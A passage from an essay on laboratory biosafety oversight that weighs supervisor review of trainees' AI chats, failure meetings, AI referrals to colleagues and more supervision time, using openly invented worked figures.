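A group could use a shared AI account and let supervisors read what trainees ask. Supervisors could then spot workarounds that the model had missed or failed to talk the trainee out of, which would in effect raise m.

No laboratory appears to have published results from doing this for safety. The closest proposal comes from a respondent to an ABSA International survey, who wanted mandatory electronic notebooks open to federal "spot-check" audits, mainly to stop laboratories from hiding dangerous materials. Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News reports that it is still unclear how companies should record AI's part in experiments when they apply to regulators, so shared records may become more common for reasons other than safety.

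Reading the department's 620 conversations a year would take only 31 hours, at three minutes each. The work would be dull, because only about one conversation in 20 would involve a trainee tempted by an unsafe workaround, and the trainee might not have mentioned the workaround. The supervisor would also have to read each conversation before the trainee acted on it.

A more serious problem is that trainees may tell the model less if a supervisor can read the conversation. Suppose they mention 40% of their dangerous plans when they think the conversation is private, and 20% when they know a supervisor might read it. In the 31 cases that go to the model, they would then mention about six plans instead of about 12. With the rates assumed earlier, the model alone would have stopped nine of the 12, so adding a supervisor would lead to fewer plans being stopped even if the supervisor caught all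 six.

That result depends on an invented figure for the drop in candour, and a supervisor might notice warning signs in a photograph or a strange question. But trainees can easily switch to personal accounts, and many scientists already use theirs for work. The supervisor would then see only the conversations that trainees didn't mind sharing.

The reporting rules could also discourage supervisors from checking trainees' AI conversations. Under NIH's draft, institutions would have to report compliance violations, such as failure to get committee approval, and post incident reports publicly. A supervisor who found an unapproved change in an old conversation might have to start that reporting process. But NIH would promise not to use voluntary near-miss reports for enforcement or funding decisions unless the incident caused an infection or an environmental release. Laboratories could make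 a similar promise about AI conversations. They could also let trainees decide which conversations to share. That would protect candour but miss people who don't realise they need help.

### Setting aside time for failures

A regular meeting about failed experiments could reach trainees who ask only a model and those who ask nobody. Asking would also be less embarrassing, because everyone, including the older students, would be expected to bring a failure. Other trainees would hear the answers, so one conversation about the clean bench could stop several people from using it.

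ABSA International's comments to NIH support "incident-based learning" and sharing biosafety knowledge. The analysis of the Hawaii explosion criticises the university for not recording earlier near misses as lessons or sharing them across the institution. Both concern incidents that people have already recognised as safety problems. A meeting about cloudy cultures would take place earlier, while everyone still thought the problem was technical.

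This also makes the meeting hard to evaluate. A group could record how many planned changes it stopped, but a low number might mean that trainees were working safely or that they weren't mentioning their plans. Nobody appears to have compared groups with and without such meetings, which would require observers at the bench.

For a group of eight, half an hour a week comes to about 200 person-hours a year. That is much more than the 31 hours of reading, but the group would also get technical help and teaching in that time. Many groups could use part of an existing meeting.

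The weekly meeting's timing is a bigger problem than its cost. A trainee whose cultures turn cloudy on Monday evening won't wait until Thursday to try again, and by then a workaround may have succeeded. If it has, and the meeting covers only failures, the trainee will have nothing to report. It would therefore help to ask everyone, including people whose experiments worked, what they changed that week and what they plan to change next.

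### Assistants that refer trainees to a colleague

A laboratory's AI assistant could name a person for the trainee to consult whenever a change might affect safety. "Ask Maria before you move the cells" is easier to act on than a general warning to consult a supervisor. The assistant could also draft a message to Maria, with the photographs and the planned change, for the trainee to send.

*Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* recommends a similar arrangement for automated platforms, with a person checking before any high-risk action. The check is easier to enforce there because the software can block the machine from starting until someone approves, whereas a chat assistant can't stop a trainee from going ahead with an experiment.

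The draft message might be useful in its own right. In a 2022 post on the mailing list archived by ILPI, Ralph Stuart, a chemical safety specialist, suggested that a well-informed chatbot could help bench workers and safety staff discuss risks in a common language, though he didn't expect it to provide a professional risk assessment.

In the invented department, however, referrals alone would help little. If trainees mention 40% of their dangerous plans, the assistant flags about 11 of the 31, and trainees drop nine of those because of the warning, leaving only two for the colleague to stop. The number of workarounds that go ahead falls from 32 to 31. If the assistant also referred 5% of harmless conversations, colleagues would get about 40 referrals a year, mostly false alarms.

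The benefit would be larger if trainees often ignored the model's warnings or if the colleague inspected the bench and found other problems. But the main obstacle is that trainees often don't mention their plans. An assistant that always asked "What will you change before the next attempt?" could do more. If that question raised the share of plans mentioned from 40% to 60%, the number of plans going ahead would fall to about 28, even without referrals.

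A laboratory could add both instructions to a shared assistant in an afternoon, but someone would have to keep the names current and make sure those people were available. The instructions would not affect trainees who used a different model, and trainees who found the questions tiresome might well switch to one. Asking a single question therefore seems better than making every trainee complete a safety questionnaire before getting a diagnosis.

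### Giving supervisors more time

If senior colleagues had more time, trainees who now ask nobody might ask them, and fewer of the others would switch to a model. Colleagues might also catch more, because they could look at the bench instead of answering from a doorway. More time could therefore improve q, s and h.

Suppose the share of trainees who would ask a colleague if there were no model rises from 60% to 80%, and the share of those trainees who switch to the model falls from half to a quarter. If colleagues still catch 60% of the workarounds they hear about and the model still catches 30%, about 27 workarounds go ahead instead of 32. If colleagues also caught 70% instead of 60%, the number would fall to about 24.

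NIH's draft makes supervision a formal duty of the principal investigator, but that doesn't give investigators more time to supervise. Groups could give a technician or experienced postdoc protected time each week to walk round the lab and answer questions. That person would need to be there when trainees get stuck, so a few evening hours might help more than extra time on a weekday morning.

AI might free up some of the time needed for supervision. If Michigan Tech's estimates are even half right, safety staff could move days of work from documents to visits. Principal investigators could likewise use models for their paperwork and spend the saved hours in the laboratory. However, the saved time won't automatically go to supervision. Lab Manager recommends using chatbots to write business cases because it leaves more time for the science, and a principal investigator under pressure to publish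 may well use the time for research too.

Medical research on asking for help suggests that supervisors' availability matters, since trainee doctors hold back from asking when seniors seem too busy. No study shows how many laboratory accidents an extra hour of supervision prevents, and more time with a colleague who has the same bad habits won't help much. More supervision is also probably the most expensive remedy, because it takes up the time of the experts whose scarcity makes AI models attractive.
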